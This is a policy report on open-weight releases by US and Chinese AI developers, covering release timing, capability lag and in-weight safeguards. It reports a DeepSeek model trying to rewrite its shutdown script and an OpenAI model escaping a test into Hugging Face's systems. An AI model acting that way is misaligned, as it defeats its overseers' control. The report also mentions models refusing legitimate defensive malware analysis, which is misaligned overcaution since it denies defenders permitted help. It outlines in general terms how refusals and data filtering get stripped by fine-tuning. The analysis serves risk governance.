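# Open-weight release practices of US and Chinese AI developers, and what they show about catastrophic-risk governance

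## What an open-weight release is and what the developer gives up

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, of an artificial intelligence model so that anyone can download and run it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has billions or trillions of weights, which are numbers it combines arithmetically with the words a user has typed to produce text. During training, an algorithm feeds the model vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next word, so the weights contain what the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

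The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers instead of publishing them. Outsiders send requests through an app, or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software use the model, and receive only the answers. Leading US developers generally keep their most capable models closed, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

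Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what most of them offer. To count a system as open source, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, requires the developer to publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. An open-weight release can leave out the data and the training code, in which case, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, users can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

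The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven degrees of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all free. The report is a survey of the evidence, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Four of the seven degrees count as closed, including one in which customers can train the model further through the developer's interface. The dividing line between open and closed is therefore whether outsiders hold a copy of the weights, not whether they can adapt the model.

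### One model through two channels

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 17 July 2026. Three days later, demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions, Scientific American reported. On 27 July, Moonshot also published the model's weights on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

A developer's flagship is the most capable model it offers at a given date. Moonshot's was K3, which the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, describes as the company's most capable model so far. Flagship openness is whether a developer publishes its flagship's weights, and after what delay. Moonshot published K3's weights after a delay of ten days. Flagship openness matters because a company can publish many small or ageing models and still keep full control of its best one.

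During those ten days, customers could reach K3 only through a service that Moonshot controlled. Such a developer can run filters that inspect requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. It can watch for signs of misuse and close the accounts responsible. When somebody finds a way around a protection, the developer can fix it on the server for every user at once. If all that fails, it can withdraw the model. These service-level safeguards run on the developer's servers and do not come with downloaded weights.

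Anthropic, a US developer of closed models, used its ability to withdraw released models in June 2026. The US government, citing national security, had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was removing both models for every customer, although it disputed the grounds for the order. The statement also describes a milder safeguard: Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to bypass the model's protections. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the withdrawn model.

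Nothing comparable could have happened to K3 after 27 July. The files for its 2.8 trillion parameters total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which is a large download but fits on an ordinary external hard drive. On the day of release, seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A company that runs its own copy decides which filters to apply, if any. Moonshot does not see the requests sent to a private copy and has no account to close. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it.

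The developer still sets the licence, the legal terms on which it offers the files. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository lets anyone copy, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. Most of its conditions are commercial. A business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence's only requirement on dangerous uses is that the user comply with applicable law. Stricter wording might not change much. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade, and conclude that technical access to weights is a more pressing concern than legal restrictions on them.

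Some safeguards are part of the released weights. These in-weight safeguards come from training, and include a learned habit of refusing to help with a weapon, or a lack of hazardous knowledge because the developer kept it out of the training data. They can be weakened by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually on much less data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, but an attacker can fine-tune it on examples of complying with harmful requests. The model then refuses less, because fine-tuning changes the weights that produced the refusals. Well-meaning users can do this by accident, and standard tests often miss the damage, as Özcan and colleagues note. Some in-weight safeguards withstand fine-tuning better than others, but once the weights are released, there are no service-level safeguards to back them up.

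The safety systems a developer runs around a model don't come with the downloaded weights, and tests of two DeepSeek models suggest how much protection is lost. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the Hangzhou company's own paper, rated the safety of the R1 model alone as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as superior with the company's risk-control system added. It also warned that users could fine-tune a public model and so compromise its built-in protections. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, later found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Someone who downloads the weights therefore starts from the 40% rate, although the guardrails left a good part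 of the problem in place. These results cover only two models from one company.

DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for releasing it openly. The company must also test every model it plans to release openly, with service-level safeguards switched off during testing. The policy was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news article based on copies saved by users.

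### Why a release cannot be reversed

A developer that regrets a release can delete the files from its own page, and platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down other people's uploads. Bengio and colleagues regard such removals as a real obstacle to casual misusers. A determined misuser can still succeed with a single copy that somebody stored at home or uploaded elsewhere. For example, after people discovered that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 could produce child sexual abuse material, the model was eventually taken down, but copies remained in circulation, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

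Flaws in published weights also persist. Companies build products on the weights, and each product inherits their vulnerabilities. When a flaw is discovered, the developer depends on all those companies to update. A standards body associated with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has similarly warned that open release widens the impact of a flawed model and complicates repairs, according to tech360.tv.

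A thief could copy closed weights, which would then be as impossible to recover as published ones. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

### Risks and benefits

The harms that matter most here are catastrophic ones, and three recur in the policies of developers in both countries:

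- **Cyberattacks**: malicious attempts to get into computer systems, networks or devices, for instance to steal or destroy information, here on a very large scale.
- **Chemical and biological weapons**: toxic chemicals, or pathogens and toxins, that someone uses deliberately to injure or kill. The fear is that a model could supply expertise that an attacker lacks.
- **Loss of control**: a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

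The wording for the third area comes from the glossary of Bengio and colleagues. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy defines it similarly, as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the policy adds harmful manipulation as a fourth area.

Open release affects the first two mainly by letting malicious users remove the model's refusals and work unobserved. Closed models can also be jailbroken, meaning that users can write prompts that get around the safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to this. But the developer of a closed model has some chance of noticing the attack and stopping it.

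A release may add little danger if comparable models are already available for download. The useful measure is therefore marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues identify two difficulties with using this measure. The effect of a release is hard to estimate in advance, and a series of small increases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one. The second difficulty grows as open-weight models improve, and by the start of 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by less than a year.

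The benefits come from the same loss of control. Anyone with the weights can run the model on local machines, so patients' records or a law firm's files never leave the building. Researchers without an AI laboratory's budget can study a capable model and look for its flaws, and developers can adapt it to languages and trades that a large company would neglect. Bengio and colleagues allow that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

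Lower cost is another attraction, but it depends on the model. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that open-weight models as a group are cheaper than the leading US systems, and that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. However, Willison found that most outside hosts of K3 at first charged exactly what Moonshot charged. Running K3 privately takes powerful hardware. The only machine listed on its page in Dell's catalogue is a data-centre server with Nvidia B300 chips.

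Open weights also make users less dependent on a single supplier, which would have helped Anthropic's customers in June 2026. They proved useful to Hugging Face that summer, after an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into its systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial US models, but their safety restrictions led them to refuse to analyse some of the malicious code. It then turned to a Chinese open-weight model, Hall reports. One incident cannot show whether open weights help attackers or defenders more overall, but it is a reason not to equate "closed" with "safe".

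### The developers

Five Chinese and five US developers account for most of the releases discussed here. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its flagship models and serves as a comparison.

| Developer | Country | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | Hangzhou company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025 |
| Alibaba | China | E-commerce and cloud group, maker of the Qwen models |
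| Moonshot AI | China | Beijing start-up, maker of the Kimi models |
| Z.ai | China | Beijing developer of the GLM models |
| Tencent | China | Owner of the WeChat app, maker of the Hunyuan models |
| Meta | United States | Owner of Facebook; its Llama models, from 2023, helped make open weights popular |
| OpenAI | United States | Maker of ChatGPT, with a separate open-weight family, gpt-oss |
| Google | United States | Maker of the closed Gemini models and the open-weight Gemma family |
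| Nvidia | United States | Chip designer that also publishes the Nemotron models |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | Start-up that brought out its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 |
| Anthropic | United States | Maker of the closed Claude models |

One question is how Chinese and US developers differ in how often they publish weights, how close the published models are to their flagships, and what safeguards they apply. Another is what any differences show. A company may publish weights because it thinks the danger is small, because it lacks the computing capacity to serve its own customers, or because it has tested the model and found it safe. The download looks the same from outside in all of these cases, and it is an open question whether a country's tendency to publish or withhold weights can show how well it governs catastrophic risk.

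## How often each side releases weights, and how near to its best model

The claim that Chinese developers are more open than US ones can refer to any of three measures. The number of releases is how many models a developer puts up for download in a given period. Flagship openness is how close the models it releases are to its best model. Capability lag is how long open-weight models take to reach a level that a closed model has already reached. A developer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

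### Alibaba on all three measures

Alibaba publishes models in many sizes. According to Willison, a software developer who logs new models on his blog, its 2026 releases included speech models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters in January, a 397-billion-parameter model in February, a 27-billion-parameter model in April and three Qwen3.8 models in August. In a simple count of releases, the smallest speech model counts as much as Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

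Alibaba uses the name "Max" for its top tier of models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through the API. Alibaba also kept Qwen3.7-Max closed in May 2026, but when it launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, it promised to release the weights the following week (Zhang, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, 2026). It later released them, and China's state news agency, Xinhua, called this the first opening of a top-tier Max model (*AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상*, 2026).

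The new policy lasted for one generation. On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a hosted service and did not release the weights. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max had also been closed, so the contrast with "earlier Qwen flagships" in Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) is too broad. Alibaba plans to open the small and medium Qwen4 models, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. It released the weights of the first, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December, as TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports.

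A closed Max model is not always much more capable than its open relatives. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, Qwen3-Max scores 144.9 and an open Qwen3 reasoning model from two months earlier scores 145.8, a difference well within the margin of error. In August 2026, the open Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on another composite, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, also scored 52, and two open Chinese models at least 27 times the size of Qwen3.8-27B scored 53.

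Developers sometimes release a flagship model's weights without all the features of the hosted version. In February 2026, Alibaba offered a hosted model called Qwen3.5-Plus alongside the open 397-billion-parameter one. An Alibaba researcher said that the two were the same model, but that the hosted version could handle about four times as much text at once and came with a search tool and a code interpreter. Users who downloaded the weights had to supply these features themselves.

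### Releases since the start of 2025

The table lists notable models by developer, with dates mainly from Willison's log and Epoch AI's database. The last column gives each model's position at launch. A dash means the entry is not applicable or not known.

| Developer | Model and launch | Weights published? | Delay after launch | Licence | Flagship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | Yes | None | MIT | Yes |
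| DeepSeek | V3.1, August 2025 | Yes | None | MIT | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V3.2, December 2025 | Yes | None | MIT | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro preview, April 2026 | Yes | None | MIT | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro 0813, August 2026 | Yes | Days | – | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | No | – | – | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | No | – | – | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Yes | 1–2 weeks | – | Yes |
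| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | No | – | – | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B, December 2026 | Yes | – | – | No |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Yes | 10–11 days | Moonshot's own | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Yes | About 12 days | – | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Yes | 3 days | MIT | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Yes | About 11 days | MIT with one added clause | Yes |
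| Z.ai | GLM-5.4, November 2026 | Not by 23 November | Promised, no date | – | Yes |
| MiniMax | M4, December 2026 | Not by 5 December | Promised within weeks | – | Yes |
| Tencent | Hy3, July 2026 | Yes | None | Apache 2.0 | – |
| Tencent | Hy4 Preview, August 2026 | Yes | None | – | – |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS-36B, August 2025 | Yes | None | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5, March 2025 | Yes | 3½ months | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
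| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Yes | None | Meta's own | Best on offer |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | No | – | – | Yes |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Yes | None | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | Yes | None | – | No |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Nano, December 2025 | Yes | None | Nvidia's own | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling, July 2026 | Yes | – | – | Yes |
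| xAI | Grok 2, August 2024 | Yes | 1 year | xAI's own | At launch only |
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | No | – | – | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude models, 2025–26 | No | – | – | Yes |

The Chinese developers in the table publish the weights of their flagship models far more often than the large US companies do, but they have started to wait longer after launch. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and V3.2 on the day it launched them. In June 2026, Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers for three days before it published the weights. By that summer, the usual pattern was to sell access first and publish the weights one to two weeks later. Moonshot followed this pattern with Kimi K3. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) dates Kimi K3 to 16 July, a day earlier than other accounts.

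Moonshot did the same with the successor, K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training after the initial text-prediction stage. It launched the model on 23 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company planned two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners before the release. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The model's Hugging Face record, *GLM-5.3*, shows that anyone can download them without applying for access.

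Two Chinese flagship models have launched, but their developers have not yet released the weights. When Willison tried GLM-5.4 on 23 November, Z.ai had promised to publish its weights after "necessary safety hardening" but had set no date. The Shanghai company MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December. MiniMax calls it the most intelligent model it has trained and plans to release the weights within weeks, according to 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). A day later, MiniMax's public repository held a technical report and a notice that the weights were coming, but no weights or licence, according to *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. The table counts both models as unpublished because a promised release is weaker evidence than a finished one. MiniMax did release the weights of the smaller M3.1 Flash on 23 October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open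 weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does not fit the Chinese pattern. It has released the weights of some smaller models but not of those behind its popular Doubao chatbot. Baidu, the search company, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025, three and a half months after launching the model, but launched ERNIE 5.0 as a closed service that November. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese developers Western readers hear about most, are among the most open in the country, so judging by them alone would overstate how open Chinese developers are.

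Among US companies, OpenAI and Google each keep their best models closed and release the weights of a separate, weaker family. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, two days before the closed GPT-5, which scores 150.0. At least two open Chinese models that were already available, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored higher than gpt-oss-120b, although the margins of error overlap. xAI, Elon Musk's company, released Grok 2's weights only when the model was a year old and the much stronger Grok 4 was already on sale.

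For the other group, open weights are the main offering. Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of its first model, Inkling. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* lists the lab with Nvidia's Nemotron project and the start-up Reflection AI as the main Western efforts to build open base models. Sequoia is a venture capital firm with an interest in such companies. Its report also says that Thinking Machines used text generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in an early stage of fine-tuning Inkling.

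The number of releases gives a similar but noisier ranking. In about a month from 31 July 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Tencent together published at least seven large or mid-sized language models. Three of these were Qwen3.8 models in different sizes, so the count depends heavily on whether a model family is counted as one release or several.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In its newest general estimate, dated 29 May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been on average four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

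Epoch AI first estimates how capable each model is and how hard each test is, which lets it compare models that took different tests. It then calculates how far open models lag behind closed ones. If an open model appears on date *D* with score *S*, and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least *S*, the lag is *D* minus *T*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) spells out this formula and applies it to the Artificial Analysis index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level.

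A lag can be short even when the difference in capability is large. On the day of that comparison, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag of 3.4 months measures only how long ago a closed model was at GLM-5.2's level, and closed models had improved a good deal since then.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by three months and about 7 points. The increase from three months to four is not good evidence that open models were losing ground. Tech Jacks Solutions gives a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points for the May figure, so the gap may not have changed. It also reports Epoch AI's warning that the true lag may be longer, because closed developers have unreleased models that outsiders cannot test.

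Open models lag further behind closed ones in some areas than in others, including cyber capabilities, which matter directly for catastrophic risk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 the best open model on that measure. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The four-month average is therefore not a reliable guide to how soon open models will gain any particular dangerous ability.

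Models released since May have narrowed the general lag, at least for a time. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Willison noted that no model with open weights, or with weights about to be released, had ever come so close to the top of the index.

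On 5 December, Artificial Analysis gave MiniMax M4 47 points, level with K3.1 Pro, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). K3.1 Pro had scored 55 in October. The model was the same, so the index must have changed, and the October and December scores cannot be compared. In MiniMax's own results, M4 was well behind Claude Fable 5.2 on harder programming tests, scoring 33.0 against 48.8 on one and 44.0 against 73.3 on another.

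Two further problems affect every estimate of this kind. The first model past a threshold often got there partly by luck, and closed models have more chances to be lucky where testers run more of them. *How far behind are open models?* calls this a winner's curse. The same post also discusses which date a measured lag belongs to. DeepSeek's R1 reached the level of OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after that model appeared. That figure is both how long open developers would take to catch up as of September 2024, when o1-preview came out, and how old the matched capability was as of January 2025. Only the second measure is available for today.

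People also confuse the lag between open and closed models with the lag between China and the United States. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, put the US lead over China at six to nine months, while Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the US advantage in quality. Both claims compare countries, regardless of whether the models are open or closed. The two lags are similar only because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Qwen4-Max is Chinese and closed, so it counts on the Chinese side when comparing countries and on the closed side when comparing forms of release.

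### Who uses the released models

Adoption figures show how far released weights spread, and nearly all of them favour Chinese models. They count different things, however.

- **Downloads**: Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, the largest share of any country, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), which carries a Xinhua report. Xinhua also cites a total of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight language models worldwide. A download is a file transfer. One company's automated system can make thousands, and a person who uses the model through a hosting service makes none.
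- **Fine-tunes**: Qwen's share of new fine-tuned and adapted versions of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Sequoia Capital takes these figures from the report of ATOM, a project that promotes American open models. They measure what developers choose to build on, but not whether anyone uses the result.
- **Text processed**: On 25 August 2026, open-weight models handled 54% of the tokens, or fragments of text, that passed through a gateway run by Vercel, a US company that hosts applications. Three days earlier the share had been 62%, Xinhua reports. Vercel's figures measure actual use, but only by its own customers, and they move a lot from one day to the next.
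- **Scientific papers**: In the first half of 2026, 22.0% of the papers that relied on a single family of language models used Qwen and 8.6% used Llama. Google's Gemma had 1.9% and OpenAI's gpt-oss 0.7%. The figures come from Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, who searched 21 million articles and used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it.

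Dunivin's study is the most careful of these sources, and it qualifies the others. After adjustment for factors such as research field, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1% of papers that used a single model family and listed a Chinese institutional affiliation, but in only 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Other open-weight models appeared in 18.5% of the second group. Much of the growth in scientific use of Chinese models has therefore been in China. This may not be true of business use. Moonshot confirmed in March 2026 that the US coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, and the legal technology firm Harvey has built a model on Kimi K3. Each of these models would add at most one fine-tune to a count like ATOM's, however many customers use it.

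### How Meta and the Chinese developers changed places

Until about 2024, the leading publisher of open weights was an American company, Meta. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open release. Dunivin found the Llama family in 58.7% of that year's papers that used several model families. By ATOM's count, Qwen accounted for 1% of new fine-tunes at the start of the year.

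Meta's policy then shifted in stages. It published two Llama 4 models in April 2025 but held back the largest, Behemoth, which was still in training. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API. Muse Spark returned Meta to the leading group, scoring 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, higher than any open-weight model in Epoch AI's data at the time.

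Chinese developers took over the role during the same period. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot released the first Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, that July. By April 2026, the highest-scoring open model in Epoch AI's data was Kimi K2.6. Among papers with several model families, Llama's share had fallen to 41.3% by the first half of 2026, compared with 62.1% for Qwen.

Meta's history suggests that the current Chinese practice may not last. Meta, a US company throughout, went from publishing its largest model to withholding its best one in less than two years. Alibaba made a similar change between August and November 2026. DeepSeek's December policy would also allow it to withhold the weights of future models in areas where they match the world's most capable, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

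## Safeguards that stay with a downloaded model

A developer can build some protections into a model before publishing its weights by training it to refuse harmful requests, keeping hazardous material out of the training data, or trying to remove a dangerous ability after training. It can also attach licence terms that forbid certain uses, but these bind only the people who download the model and do not change the model itself.

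### Refusals, and abilities removed after training

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Refusal training comes afterwards and uses far less data. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or has it write several answers and rewards the ones that decline. The model learns to refuse such requests, but it still has the knowledge needed to answer them.

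This makes refusals fragile in open-weight models. People can fine-tune them away or edit the weights to suppress them. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), a Swedish summary of articles in the South China Morning Post and The Decoder, describes this kind of editing as easy. Some developers also publish a base model, which has been pretrained but has had no refusal training.

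Refusals also hinder legitimate work, because a defender studying an attack and an attacker planning one may send the same request. Techkoll reports that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example, in which Claude and other models refused to help investigate but a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did help.

Unlearning is meant to remove an ability from a model after training. The developer trains the finished model to do badly on a chosen subject, such as dangerous pathogens, while preserving its performance on everything else. This tends to damage related knowledge too, so a model that has unlearned pathogens may be less useful to someone working on vaccines. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of training data, also found that safeguards added after pretraining withstood a far smaller amount of hostile fine-tuning than leaving the hazardous material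 out from the start. This is probably because methods applied after pretraining suppress knowledge that is still present in the weights.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Developers who filter data remove hazardous material from the pretraining text before training begins. Someone who later wants the model to have that knowledge must collect the missing text and train the model on it, which is more work than undoing refusal training.

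*Deep Ignorance* tested how well filtering pretraining data protects a model against later fine-tuning on harmful text. The researchers trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using a multi-stage filter to remove text relevant to biological weapons. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. For an attacker, 300 million tokens is a lot of specialist text to gather, although it is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a large model's pretraining data.

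The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the filter targeted dual-use text, meaning text with both peaceful and harmful uses, so applying it also weakens related abilities that legitimate biologists use.

The study measured knowledge as a proxy for the ability to cause harm, not that ability itself. Filtered models could still use hazardous information when somebody supplied it with the question. This weakness has grown since 2025 because current open models can take in far more text at once. Tencent's Hy4, for example, can take in about a million tokens. A private copy has no filter for the supplied text unless its owner adds one. Hy4 is also more than 100 times the size of the models in the experiment, and larger models may infer more from the text left after filtering.

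Filtering has held up much worse in biological models, which learn from genetic sequences instead of prose. The developers of Evo 2, one such open model, left the genomes of certain viruses out of its training data. Researchers tried to recover the missing knowledge through further training and by examining the model's internal activity. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that some of it came back with minimal effort and that some had never really been absent. Genomes share many patterns, so a model may be able to infer a good deal about the excluded viruses from other organisms. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes how a non-expert with an AI coding agent undid Evo 2's filtering in a weekend. GovAI thinks the actual risk of misuse is most likely low, though, because better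 biological models are already public.

The Princeton researchers accept that filtering has given language models some robustness. The evidence supports filtering where the danger lies in specific facts that a model is unlikely to work out for itself. The evidence is weaker where a model can rebuild the missing ability from related material, as may be true of hacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities resembles software development, which AI agents already do well. A developer could delete every hacking manual from the training data, and the model could still know a lot about how programs fail.

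### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent applied data filtering to cybersecurity when it launched Hy4, its new flagship, on 4 November 2026. 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's article on the launch, gives the details from Tencent's blog. The company kept training data on repairing vulnerabilities and on writing proofs of concept, which are small programs that demonstrate that a vulnerability is real. It removed material on:

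- exploiting vulnerabilities;
- reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code;
- penetration testing, in which specialists break into a system to find its weak points, normally with the owner's permission.

Defensive and offensive security work overlap. Many attacks begin with a proof of concept, which shows how to trigger a flaw. Defenders routinely use reverse engineering to take malicious software apart and penetration testing to find holes before criminals do. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* takes the opposite view to Tencent's. If its argument is right, defensive-only training makes a model less useful to the people it is supposed to protect.

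Tencent's security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign of a raised risk that it would help people break into software or get around protections, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters' reporting. In biology, the company's case rested on the model's limits. Internal experts reviewed records of its work and found it had a good command of basic biology but limited ability to turn that knowledge into workable experimental plans. They found no evidence that it would substantially lower the barrier to causing biological or chemical harm, 智东西 reports.

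These results do not show that the filtering worked. Tencent acknowledged in the same blog post that Hy4 is still well behind the best closed models, and a weaker model might pass the same tests without filtering. Training a second version on unfiltered data and comparing the two would show whether filtering made a difference. That is affordable at 6.9 billion parameters but very expensive at Hy4's 770 billion. Tencent also trained Hy4 to carry out long tasks and to operate command-line tools and graphical programs, according to its press release. Those skills are useful for office work but would also help in an attack.

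At launch, Tencent promised to publish Hy4's weights and a safety report later, and it released both 16 days afterwards, on 20 November. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026) reports that the safety report, which Tencent calls a System Card, describes the company's evaluation methods, test results and the known risks. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, and Tencent supplied resources for fine-tuning them, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

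Tencent also published Hy4's base model, as it had done two days earlier for Hy4 flash, a smaller model with about 220 billion parameters. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯Hy4 flash正式开源* (2026) notes that the base version of Hy4 flash has had no training for conversation. Filtered pretraining data is the only one of these technical safeguards that could still apply to a base model. Tencent says it did its cyber filtering during training, which could mean pretraining, the later stages or both. If it filtered only the later stages, the base model would still contain whatever the pretraining text taught it about hacking.

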